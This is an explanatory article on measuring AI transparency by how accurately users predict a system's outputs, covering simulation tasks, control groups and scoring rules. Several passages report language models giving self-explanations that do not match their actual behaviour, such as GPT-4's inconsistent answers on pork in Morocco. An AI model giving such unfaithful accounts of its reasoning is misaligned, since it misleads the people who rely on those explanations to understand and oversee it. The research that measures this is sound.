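# Measuring AI transparency by the accuracy of users' mental models

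## What is a mental model of an AI system, and why measure how accurate it is?

A mental model of an AI system is a person's internal picture of that system, used to reason about it and predict what it will do. The picture can be wrong without the person noticing. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of someone who works with a coding agent, an AI program that reads and edits a software project's files on its own. The user believes that the agent cannot read any file listed in .gitignore. This list tells Git, a program that records a project's history, which files to leave out, and programmers often include files that contain passwords. The list does not by itself stop other programs from opening those files. If the agent opens a password file while tracing a bug, it may send the passwords to the outside company that runs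 its language model. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a reported incident, and whether the belief is false depends on the agent and its settings.

Companies and researchers try to prevent such mistakes with transparency interventions, which are anything they give users to help them understand an AI system better, such as an explanation of an answer, a confidence score, a disclosure, or a lesson. Asking users afterwards whether they understand the system measures how well they think they understand it. A more direct test is to have users predict what the system will do, or describe how they think it works, and score their answers against its real behavior.

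Psychologists used the concept of a mental model before computer scientists did. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of "small-scale models" of reality, and to Philip Johnson-Laird, who developed it into a theory in the early 1980s. Mental models are usually defined as lasting knowledge structures that people use to describe, explain and predict the world. A person can "run" a mental model to get a prediction, which makes it possible to score the model's accuracy.

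Donald Norman, who applied the idea to the use of machines, stressed how rough these models are. Some people press the clear key on a calculator many more times than necessary. Their model of the calculator is poor, but they still get the right answers. John Carroll and Judith Olson's 1988 handbook chapter, which Sanchez and colleagues follow, describes how people build these models by using the system and drawing on what they already know and expect. The .gitignore mistake fits this well, since the user has applied one tool's rule to another.

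Norman also distinguished between the system, the engineers' model of it, the user's model of it, and the researcher's model of the user's model. Researchers can't inspect a user's mental model directly, so they infer it from interviews, drawings, thinking aloud or predictions by the user. If they infer it badly, a user with a sound model may look confused.

### Functional and structural models

People can work the controls of a refrigerator without knowing the thermodynamics of refrigeration. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) uses this example to argue that a mental model need not describe a system's insides, as long as it lets the user work out what would happen if they did something different. Someone who knows only how the dial changes the temperature has a functional model of the refrigerator, which covers what it does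 and how to use it. A structural model covers how it works inside, including the compressor, coolant and thermostat.

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) compared people taught only a functional model of a system with people also taught a structural one. The system, AuPair, was an internet radio service that picked songs and let listeners correct its picks. All 62 participants had a 15-minute tutorial on starting a station and steering it. Half had another 15 minutes on how the system worked internally, such as how it found similar artists by weighing the words in descriptions of their music. Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions about which action would best bring a station closer to a stated goal. The group with the structural lesson scored higher on both the first and fifth days. The questions were about using the system, so learning how it worked seems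 to have improved people's functional models too, although that group also had twice as much teaching.

The user who trusts .gitignore makes a functional error (believing the agent will not open this file) and probably an underlying structural one (believing the list works as a lock). With language models, it can be hard to tell which system a belief is about. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) points out that people may not distinguish between the original model, its adapted versions and the application around them. A language model alone cannot open a file on a user's computer, but the agent around it can open the file and pass the text to the model. A user who thinks the AI cannot open files might therefore be right about the model but wrong about the product.

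People also hold beliefs about AI that the two terms do not cover. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that researchers also elicit analogies and views of the system as a kind of person. Some of the studies test how well users understand one system, while others collect lay theories about a whole class of systems. Scoring for accuracy best suits beliefs about a particular system, because they can be checked against its definite behavior.

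### What a user can be right or wrong about

A hospital case in Lipton (2016), *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, shows why asking whether someone "understands" a system is not enough. Rich Caruana and colleagues had described a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less at risk. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma got more aggressive treatment, so fewer of them died.

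A doctor who uses this model may know what it will output, when it will err, and why it answers as it does, or only some of these. The doctor may know that it gives a lower score to a patient with asthma, but not that this score would mislead a hospital deciding who needs urgent care. The model gives the lower score because its data reflect treatment as well as illness, and these patients' low risk depended on the care they received. Someone could learn to predict the scores quite well from a few dozen cases and still put patients with asthma last in line for care.

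Popowski and colleagues likewise treat predicting an AI's behavior and detecting its errors as distinct tasks. A system's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. To find it, a user must know something about both the system and the right answers.

The choice of cases matters just as much. The .gitignore user may correctly predict nearly everything the agent does in a working week, so an average over ordinary cases would give that user a high score, barely lowered by the one false belief. Anyone who claims that a mental model is accurate therefore needs to say what it is accurate about and for which task.

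### The kinds of transparency intervention

Some interventions describe a system as a whole. Disclosures cover its purpose, its training data, or how often it fails. User training, such as the AuPair tutorial, teaches people how to use the system or how it works. Developers can also build a system simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, or show users a simple model fitted to the behavior of a complicated one.

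Others concern a single output. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe a classifier that labels a photograph a cat with probability 0.93, which is a confidence score. A feature attribution marks which parts of the input counted most toward the output. For this photograph, it might be a heatmap that highlights the whiskers and claws. An explanation by example shows cases similar to the current one, as when a system supports its diagnosis of a tumor by showing earlier tumors that look like it.

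A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. Suppose a model that handles refunds turns a customer down and writes, "The purchase was more than thirty days ago." The sentence gives a reason for this refusal and also suggests that the model would have approved the same request twenty days after the purchase.

### From explanation to performance

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) offers a hypothesis about why a better mental model should help users. Instruction would give the user a first mental model of the system, and experience, including the system's explanations, would refine it. With a better model, the user would trust the system when it deserves trust, rely on it accordingly, and perform better at the task. The paper provides separate measures for each stage.

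In *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), they later called the chain deficient as a psychological model and used it mainly to mark where something needs measuring. People rarely take in an explanation once and move on, and an explanation can overwhelm them with detail, dampen their curiosity and strengthen a flawed mental model.

Scoring users' predictions tests the link from explanation to mental model. An experimenter gives an explanation to some people but not others, then compares how well the two groups predict the system. If the group with the explanation does better, they have learned something true about the system's behavior from it. Later links, such as the one from mental model to performance, need separate tests. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that was set up to sometimes make ungrammatical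 suggestions. Participants who had watched a video on how the assistant worked understood it better than those who had learned only how to use it, but their letters had more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suspect overtrust. Better understanding did not bring better performance in this study, so testing understanding alone would have made the video look like a success.

Experimenters often collect other measures alongside mental model accuracy, and the measures are easy to confuse. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand. Their questionnaire has people rate statements such as "This explanation of how the [tool] works is satisfying." People tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so feeling that they understand is weak evidence that they do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared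 five explanation methods and found that users' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped them predict the model's output.

Trust is an attitude toward the system. On Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale, users rate whether the tool's outputs are very predictable, but a user who strongly agrees can still be bad at predicting them. Reliance is what people do with an output, whether they follow it, check it or override it. An accurate mental model should make someone rely on a system more in some cases and less in others, so a high rate of reliance doesn't show that the mental model is accurate. Good performance doesn't show this either. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Berry and Broadbent in which people could run a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect.

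Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the output, regardless of how any user understands it. Suppose the refund model refused because the customer's message was rude. Its explanation about thirty days is then unfaithful, and a customer who believes it will wrongly expect a polite tone to make no difference. But if rude messages mostly come from people with old purchases, the false explanation will still help customers predict most decisions correctly. A perfectly faithful explanation might consist of millions of numbers that no customer could use. Lipton, writing as the European Union prepared a right to explanation, thought it an open question how anyone could prove an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing". Prediction tests can help answer that question but cannot settle it, because they check what people expect of the system, not what happens inside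 it.

### Where the measure came from

Researchers were asking people to predict what computer systems would do well before the current wave of AI. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Muramatsu and Pratt as an example of this prediction task. In machine learning, the idea became known as simulatability, a term whose meaning has since changed.

Lipton treated simulatability as a demanding property of the model itself. A model is simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind or, more concretely, can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation by hand in a reasonable time. No type of model passes automatically. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails, a deep decision tree may fail too, and a small neural network might be easier to follow than either. Lipton noted that the criterion can be split into the size of the model and the length of the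 calculation for one answer, because a decision tree may be enormous while the path from its root to any one answer stays short. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the strict sense of the term and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned simulation into an experiment on people. They complained that the field judged interpretability by a sense of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed two tasks, among other remedies. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output", so a participant who correctly predicts a mistake scores a point. In their version of counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, an output and an explanation, and says what would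 have to change for the model to give some other output. They allowed for variants, and in a common one the experimenter changes the input and the participant predicts the new output.

For these tasks, simulatability can mean how well someone predicts a system's outputs from the information they have about it, whether or not they can trace the calculation. This looser sense covers systems that Lipton's excludes, such as large language models. No one can work through such a model by hand, but Popowski and colleagues observe that most people could probably predict how one would sort social media posts into political and non-political.

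DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made such tests part of its explainable AI program. The program began in May 2017 with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth, which included Hoffman's institute, working on the psychology of explanation. DARPA defined an explainable system as one that conveys, among other things, how it will behave in the future. Gunning and Aha accordingly list the user's mental model as a separate measure, alongside satisfaction, task performance and trust. This measure covers understanding of single decisions and of the overall model, judgment of its strengths and weaknesses, and two kinds of prediction, "What will it do" and "How do I intervene". The evaluation plan called for people to use each system with full explanations, with partial explanations and with none, and also to use a baseline system that could not explain itself.

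## How is a prediction task built and scored?

A forward simulation study has the same basic design as DARPA's plan, comparing people who see explanations with people who see none. Participants first watch the system handle some cases and then predict its output on new ones. The experimenter counts how many predictions match the system's output, whether or not that output was right. Participants can score well because they know the system, but also because they know the subject, read the answer off the explanation, or guess the most common output. Most of the work in designing such a study goes into ruling out the last three.

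### Running a forward simulation study

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested people on a system that labeled photographs as huskies or wolves. The system had learned from biased pictures and relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Participants had to work this out from examples. In the training phase, they saw five photographs with the system's answers, and some participants also saw heatmaps of the regions that most influenced each answer. In the test phase, they predicted the system's answers for seven new photographs, without heatmaps. They went through this cycle three times so the researchers could see how predictions changed as participants saw more examples.

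Participants can also train by making predictions and getting feedback. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), participants made 40 forward predictions about a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms, and learned the network's answer after each one.

Colin and colleagues hid the heatmaps during the test because an explanation can reveal the answer. A heatmap that encoded only the system's answer would let people predict perfectly while teaching them nothing about how the system works. Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation task has this weakness because it shows the explanation together with the test input. *Evaluating Explainable AI* gives the example of LIME, a method that explains one output by fitting a simple linear model around it. LIME's explanation includes a predicted probability, so a participant can usually read the output from it.

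If the explanation is hidden during the test, the score partly measures memory. Some students in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, who could not look back at their 16 training examples, found it hard to retain what they had learned. Colin and colleagues let participants consult earlier examples during the test. How much hiding the explanation matters depends on its type. Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave some people a decision tree that approximated the mushroom classifier. They predicted 79% of the classifier's answers with the tree on the screen but only 64% from memory, while people given a list of numerical weights did about equally well either way. Testing only from memory would therefore underestimate how useful the tree is in a workplace where it stays on the screen.

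Test cases should also differ enough from the training cases that a predictor can't succeed just by remembering similar ones. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built such a test for language models, *ALMANACS*, in which another language model makes the predictions. Each scenario has five blanks, and some of the phrases that fill them are left out of the training set. Predicting the answers to the test questions therefore takes some understanding of how the model responds to new circumstances.

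#### The control group

People learn something about a system from watching it, even without explanations, so without a baseline, all of their accuracy might be credited to the explanations. Colin and colleagues therefore included a baseline group that saw the same photographs and answers but no heatmaps. After the third round of training, this group correctly predicted 63% of the husky system's answers, while the group with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, one of six methods in the study, predicted 84%.

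A heatmap might also help just by making people look at the photographs for longer. To check this, another group got heatmaps that marked visually striking regions and were unrelated to the classifier. They correctly predicted 61% of the classifier's answers, slightly fewer than the baseline group, so extra attention probably doesn't explain Grad-CAM's advantage.

A study can also compare each person's predictions before and after they see explanations. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output on new cases, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and predicted the same new cases a second time. This keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison, which matters in a study with only 32 students. Colin and colleagues object that this fixed order lets people improve through practice. Everyone saw explanations in the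 second round, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of studying the examples again. Using separate groups avoids this problem but requires more participants.

#### Chance, pay and sample size

A participant who guesses at random between two outputs will be right half the time. But if a system approves 80% of loan applications, a participant who always predicts approval will score 80% on a random sample. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose test cases in which the AI gave each of its two labels half the time, so always predicting the same label would score 50%.

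Chance also limits what a short test can show about one person. Colin and colleagues gave each participant 21 test photographs. About one in five people who guess at random on a test of that length will get 13 or more right, or at least 62%. Averages over a group vary less, but twenty answers from one person provide less information than twenty answers from twenty people, because someone who has misunderstood the system will tend to repeat the mistake. Colin and colleagues had about 30 people in each group. *Evaluating Explainable AI* had over 2,100 responses but few participants, and its results had large uncertainty. For example, LIME raised accuracy on data about people's incomes by 11 percentage points, give or take 9.

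Experimenters can calculate in advance how many participants they need. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied a model that estimated apartment prices in New York. They measured how much participants' own price estimates differed from the model's. After a small pilot, they chose a sample size that would give them an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between two groups on this measure. Their first experiment had 1,250 participants. They also registered their hypotheses beforehand, which stops researchers from presenting a favorable comparison they picked out afterwards as the one they had planned.

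These participants each received a flat $2.50, so a careful prediction earned no more than a careless one. A bonus for accuracy would give people a reason to try harder, but experimenters often rely on screening instead, which changes who is in the sample. Bin Rawshan and colleagues kept 340 people and excluded another 300 who failed questions about the interface and the explanations. Their results describe people who could already read the explanations, so a company that doesn't screen its customers this way should expect lower scores.

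### The task-solving shortcut

Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. A participant who knows the subject well but knows nothing about the system gives the true answer to every question as their prediction. Those predictions are correct on 90% of the trials. Predicting an output by solving the task is called the task-solving shortcut.

Including more of the system's mistakes in the test fixes this. If the system errs on half the test items, the same participant matches its answers only on the other half and scores 50%. To do better, a participant must know something about when the system errs.

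*Evaluating Explainable AI* balanced its forward test by using equal numbers of correct positive, wrong positive, correct negative and wrong negative outputs. One of its models judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative and was right about 81% of the time. On unselected reviews, a student who read each review correctly would have matched the model about 81% of the time, more than the 63% that students averaged on the movie-review tests before they saw any explanations. In the balanced test, the model was right on half the items and labeled half of them positive, so neither judging the reviews correctly nor always giving the same answer could beat 50%.

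In counterfactual simulation, most small changes to an input leave the output unchanged, so a participant who always predicts "no change" could score well. To prevent this, *Evaluating Explainable AI* chose the changed inputs so that the output stayed the same half the time.

Balancing a test equally between the system's correct answers and its errors makes it less like ordinary use. Suppose a participant predicts 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the errors. They would score 60% on the balanced test. In daily work with a system that is right 90% of the time, the same person would predict 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%, or 76%, of its answers. A participant who always gives the true answer would predict 90%, despite missing every error. Reporting accuracy separately for correct answers and errors shows the difference between these two people, which either average alone can hide.

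Experimenters can also choose a task that participants cannot solve. Colin and colleagues used photographs of leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart. In a preliminary study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that participants could not use what they knew about mushrooms. Mills and colleagues asked language models questions with no objectively correct answer, such as moral dilemmas.

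People can predict a system's answers by solving the problems themselves. A control group that sees no explanations does not correct for this, because an explanation can make people better at the task itself. Mills and colleagues give the example of a system that answers calculus questions and whose "explanations" are really short lessons in calculus. People who read the lessons would solve more problems, and so would predict more of the system's answers than the control group, even though the lessons contain nothing about the system.

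### Scoring the gain from an explanation

The simplest measure of what an explanation adds is the simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

If accuracy rises from 0.82 to 0.86, the gain is 0.04. This looks small, but people who already predict 82% of the outputs can only improve by another 0.18. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

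normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Here that is 0.04/0.18, so the explanation removed about 22% of the errors people would otherwise have made. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means the explanation made predictions worse.

Colin and colleagues instead divide accuracy with the explanation by accuracy without it, and call the result utility. Grad-CAM's score after the third round is 84.1/62.9, or 1.34. The choice between this ratio and the normalized gain can reverse a ranking, as the same rise of 0.04 shows at different starting points:

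| Accuracy without → with explanation | Gain | Normalized gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.54 | 0.04 | 8% | 1.08 |
| 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.04 | 22% | 1.05 |
| 0.95 → 0.99 | 0.04 | 80% | 1.04 |

The ratio favors explanations of systems that are hard to predict, while the normalized gain favors explanations of systems that people already predict well. Either measure can be used, but a comparison across systems means little unless the researchers also report accuracy with and without the explanation.

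The normalized gain becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 100%, because the denominator approaches zero. Suppose participants make 200 predictions without an explanation and get 98% right, which leaves four errors. If the explanation removes two of them, the normalized gain is 50%. One more correct answer makes it 75%, and one fewer makes it 25%. With a baseline of 60%, there are 80 errors to remove, and one answer changes the result by just over one percentage point. Negative values can also become very large. If accuracy falls from 98% to 90% with the explanation, the normalized gain is −400%. At a baseline of exactly 100%, the formula divides by zero. Mayne and colleagues therefore warn that researchers need to choose the cases and predictors carefully for the measure to be statistically meaningful.

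### When a system has many possible outputs

Right-or-wrong scoring suits a system with two possible outputs, but it makes little sense for a model that estimates apartment prices, because hardly anyone will predict the exact figure. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues scored each prediction by its distance from the model's estimate. If the model estimates $1,200,000 and a participant predicts $1,100,000, the error is $100,000. They also asked participants separately what they thought the apartment had sold for, which let participants who thought the model was wrong say so without distorting their prediction of its output.

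Predictions about game-playing systems are harder to score, because moves do not lie on a scale the way prices do. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had 86 people predict an AI agent's moves in a version of tic-tac-toe with 36 squares, where four in a row won. Ten people predicted the first move correctly, three the second and three the third, while about nine in ten predicted the fourth, which won the game. When nearly everyone fails or succeeds, researchers can't tell from the scores whether one group understands the agent better than another. The researchers had given eight groups different combinations of explanations, and they found no significant differences between the groups when they scored predictions as right or wrong.

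It also scores every wrong answer zero, whether the participant picks the agent's second choice or its thirtieth. Koujalgi and colleagues give partial credit based on the agent's evaluation of the moves. Before each move, their agent assigns every square a value, which is its estimated chance of winning from there minus its estimated chance of losing, and then plays the square with the highest value. These values allow several graded scores.

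Loss in Value is the value of the agent's move minus the value of the move the participant predicted. On the first move, the agent's best square had a value of 0.2118 and the second best had 0.2009, so a participant who predicted the second-best square had a loss of 0.0109. On the second move, the top two values were 0.2438 and 0.2011, so the same kind of miss gave a loss of 0.0427, about four times as much. The loss was smaller on the first move because the agent was nearly indifferent between its top two squares.

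Loss in Rank counts how many places the predicted move ranks below the agent's choice, so both of those misses have a loss of one. It is useful when the values have no clear meaning, but it doesn't distinguish a close decision from an easy one. A coarser version converts ranks to school grades, with an A for any of the agent's top four squares, a B for the next four, and an F for anything below sixteenth place.

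The last measure scores a group instead of a person. It ranks the squares by how many members of the group predicted each one, and compares this list with the agent's ranking. The researchers began with an existing measure, rank-biased overlap, which measures how much the tops of two lists overlap at every depth and gives more weight to the first places. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. In one group everyone correctly predicted the fourth move, so the group's list contained a single square. Rank-biased overlap gave this group 0.57, because its list had no second or third entry, and gave 0.65 to a group in which some people had chosen the agent's third-best square. The researchers changed the formula so that a list's score no longer drops because it has run out of entries, which raised the two scores to 1.00 and 0.96 respectively.

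Graded scoring changed the scores for some moves more than it changed the conclusions. Only three people had predicted the second move exactly, but 62% had picked another square that earned an A, so most scores moved from the bottom of the scale to the top. Under Loss in Rank, one group did worse on the first move (p = 0.04), but this is weak evidence because the researchers had compared the groups in several ways. They also rescored an earlier study of 124 people that used a game with four possible actions, and again found no significant differences between its groups. When most participants make the same prediction, any scoring rule gives most of them the same score.

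#### What Loss in Value showed with 69 participants

A second study with a similar game provided more data for calculating Loss in Value. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a game's explanations. Of the 69 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, 34 used the original version and 35 used one that its developers had redesigned to suit a wider range of users. Participants watched three games between two AI agents. Before each move by one of the agents, they predicted which square it would choose, gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

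Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, scored the 17 predictions from this study both ways. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the versions only on the last prediction, while Loss in Value showed visible differences on six. The researchers traced these six differences to the redesigned version's list of the five squares that the agent had valued most on its previous move. On three of the six predictions, the game was still heading the same way, so the old list was a good guide to the next move. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people with the list chose an outdated square from it significantly more often than people without it. Loss in Value, unlike right-or-wrong scoring, also showed that women predicted the agent significantly better than men with both versions.

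The researchers identified the six differences by looking at plots, so some may be noise. The explanation for them is still useful to a designer, who could remove the list or mark it as out of date. An average over all 17 predictions would have combined the moves where the list helped with those where it hurt.

Partial credit has two limits. First, it requires the system's values for the moves it did not choose, which a system that outputs only its decision doesn't supply. Second, people can still score well by solving the task themselves instead of predicting the system. A good tic-tac-toe player who has never seen the agent will tend to pick strong squares, and a competent agent gives strong squares high values, so the player's Loss in Value will be low without any knowledge of this agent. Balancing the test by errors would mean including moves on which the agent plays badly.

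### Predictions given as probabilities

Scoring can also account for how confident the participant was. For example, the refund model from the previous section might refuse a request that one customer gave a 95% chance of approval and another gave 55%. Right-or-wrong scoring marks both predictions as wrong, even though the first customer firmly held a false belief about the model and the second came close to saying they didn't know.

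The Brier score separates them. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and lower is better:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The confident customer scores 0.95², or about 0.90, and the uncertain one scores 0.55², or about 0.30. Anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the model had approved the request, the confident customer would have scored 0.0025 and the uncertain one about 0.20. Lower scores are better, so a confident prediction scores better than an uncertain one when the mental model is right, but much worse when it is wrong.

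The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so people get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a customer thinks the chance of approval is 70%. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, while exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30 (lower is better). If the score were the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, without squaring, stating 70% would give 0.42 and stating 100% would give 0.30. An experimenter who paid participants by that rule would reward them for overstating their confidence.

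Many studies already ask participants how confident they are, but not in a form that can be scored this way. A 4 has no defined probability on Hamid and colleagues' scale from 1 to 10 or on Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' five-point scale. Asking "How many times out of 100 would the system approve this?" would give a probability to score.

### When the system answers at random

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the refund model approves a particular request on 70% of runs. Someone who knows this rate and has to predict a single answer will say "approve" and be wrong 30% of the time. These misses should not be counted as errors in the person's mental model.

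Probability forecasts help, but a single run is still a poor standard. The customer who correctly says 70% gets an expected Brier score of 0.21, not 0. In general, if the participant states p and the system's true rate is q, the expected score has two parts:

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A forecast's expected squared error has two parts: the participant's own error and the system's randomness, which no participant can reduce. Experimenters can isolate the participant's error by running the system many times on the same input, or by reading the probability from the model directly, and comparing the forecast with that rate. If the rate is 70%, a participant who says 95% has an error of 0.25², or 0.0625, and a participant who says 70% has none.

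Mills and colleagues score predictions in *ALMANACS* this way. They take the probability that a language model gives to answers such as "Yes", divide it by the total for "Yes" and "No", and compare the result with the predicted probability. Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which comes from another proper scoring rule, one based on logarithms:

divergence = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

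The divergence is zero when the forecast equals the true rate, and it penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. With a true rate of 70%, a forecast of 95% has a divergence of 0.32 and a forecast of 50% has a divergence of 0.08. Their squared errors are much closer, at 0.0625 and 0.04. A forecast of 100% has an infinite divergence because it gives no probability to an answer that sometimes occurs. Mills and colleagues also report the average absolute difference, which is easier to interpret, and a rank correlation, which shows how well the predictor can tell which questions are more likely to get a "Yes". As a baseline, they score a simple forecaster that always gives the model's average rate of "Yes", which serves the same purpose as chance accuracy in a right-or-wrong test.

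Studies that keep right-or-wrong scoring can instead lower the maximum score to account for the system's randomness. Mayne and colleagues ran two language models repeatedly on the same questions and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always names the model's most frequent answer. For Qwen3-32B, one of the two models, this predictor would reach a normalized gain of 78%, so the 36% they measured with the model's self-explanations is nearly half of what was attainable. The same correction applies to the earlier example, where accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.86. If the system's randomness limits any predictor to 0.92, the largest possible gain is 0.10 instead of 0.18, and the measured gain of 0.04 is 40% of the maximum rather than 22%.

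## What do counterfactual questions reveal about language models' explanations of themselves?

In counterfactual simulation, a person sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a changed version of that question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, and explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork for religious reasons and that a BLT contains bacon. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The facts in the explanation were right, so checking them would not have alerted the user to this inconsistency.

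Counterfactual simulation is a harder test for an explanation than forward simulation. In forward simulation, an explanation can help just by revealing the answer it accompanies, which is why Colin and colleagues hid their heatmaps during the test. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor already knows the first answer, and the model wrote its explanation without seeing the second question. The explanation therefore helps only if it gives a reason that the model also applies to the new case.

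### Generality and precision

Chen and colleagues were the first to run this test on explanations that language models write freely in their own words. They gave each explanation two scores. Simulation precision is the share of changed questions on which a person's prediction from the explanation matches the model's actual answer. Simulation generality is how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of the questions

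The study measured how similar two questions are by their shared words or by a program's estimate of how close they are in meaning. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions. An explanation may cover few questions and be right about them, or cover many and be wrong about half. Across the explanations in the study, generality and accuracy had almost no correlation (between −0.01 and 0.05), so neither score can replace the other.

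Both scores leave out questions that the explanation does not settle. Suppose a model explains an answer by claiming that omnivores can use chopsticks. Pigs are omnivores, so annotators should predict that the model will say pigs can use chopsticks, even though the claim is silly. If the model claimed only that omnivores can eat meat, annotators should reply that they cannot guess. Without this option they would have to answer at random, and precision would move toward 50% even if the explanation was accurate on the questions it did settle. But precision does not show how many questions were left out. On the study's yes-or-no questions, annotators could make a prediction for only 59% of the changed versions.

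People disagree about what an explanation implies. One model, asked whether monkeys or humans live longer, explained its answer by comparing their lifespans. Some annotators thought they could predict its answer about turtles and sharks, since it would presumably compare lifespans again. Others declined because the explanation didn't include the lifespan of either animal. To reduce such disagreement, Chen and colleagues told annotators to judge whether the explanation logically entails an answer, accepting the model's claims even when they were wrong and filling any gaps with common sense. Agreement was still only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although all the annotators had passed a qualifying exam.

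GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, where each answer depends on combining several facts, and picked the more helpful of two replies to an online post. They explained their answers either beforehand, in a step-by-step chain of thought, or afterwards, in a post-hoc explanation. Language models then wrote ten changed questions for each StrategyQA explanation and six for each explanation of a choice between replies. People made the predictions for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 made them for the other task.

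GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on StrategyQA and 92% to 93% on the replies. GPT-3.5's were about six percentage points lower on both. Chen and colleagues had expected reasoning given before an answer to reveal more about it than a justification added later, but they found no clear difference. They also checked that the measure can detect bad explanations by making a model justify the answer it had rejected, which lowered precision from 83% to 38%.

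Other people rated how convincing the explanations were, and their ratings had a correlation of about 0.02 with precision. Noise in the ratings cannot explain this, because the raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38. A developer who trains a model to write explanations that people approve of therefore has no reason to expect those explanations to help people predict the model better.

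Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, which seems poor. The study cannot show how much the explanations contributed to this result, because nobody predicted the answers without seeing them. The models answered 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, so a person who knew the facts and ignored the explanations might have predicted a similar share of the models' answers to the changed questions.

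### Summaries and medical advice

Measuring precision requires a definite prediction to check, but no one can predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore score the contents of an output. They split an explanation into separate points, such as "include the key event" and "include quotes". A new article counts as a fair test if it contains material that fits each point. Precision is the share of the points that appear in the model's summary of that article.

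They applied this to news summaries and to answers to patients' questions from a Taiwanese health website. For the medical task, they divided the points into details about the patient and recommendations. They used the patient details to decide whether a new question was a fair test, and looked for the recommendations in the new answer. Student annotators did the checking. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of its summaries had a precision of 0.81 when written before the summaries and 0.89 when written after them. For medical advice, the figures were 0.51 and 0.59. The medical explanations were also much less general, at 0.20 to 0.26 compared with about 0.50 for summaries.

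Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models can describe a skill, such as picking out what matters in an article, better than they can describe how they use stored knowledge. A small new detail can also change medical advice completely. A model might tell someone who gets chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if they add that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, it may tell them to stop taking it.

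The two tasks differ in other ways that favor summaries. The researchers told the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract and to mention nothing specific to the article. Most readers would expect a news summary to include the key event without any explanation, so high precision here may reflect how summaries are usually written. On the medical task, GPT-4 Turbo, which also did the splitting, divided only 57% of the explanations correctly, compared with 96% for summaries, and only 52 of its 90 new questions were fair tests. But bad splitting probably isn't the main cause of the low medical precision. When the model could see its original explanation while writing its new answers, precision rose to 1.00, so answers that follow their explanation can score well.

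### The choice of changed questions

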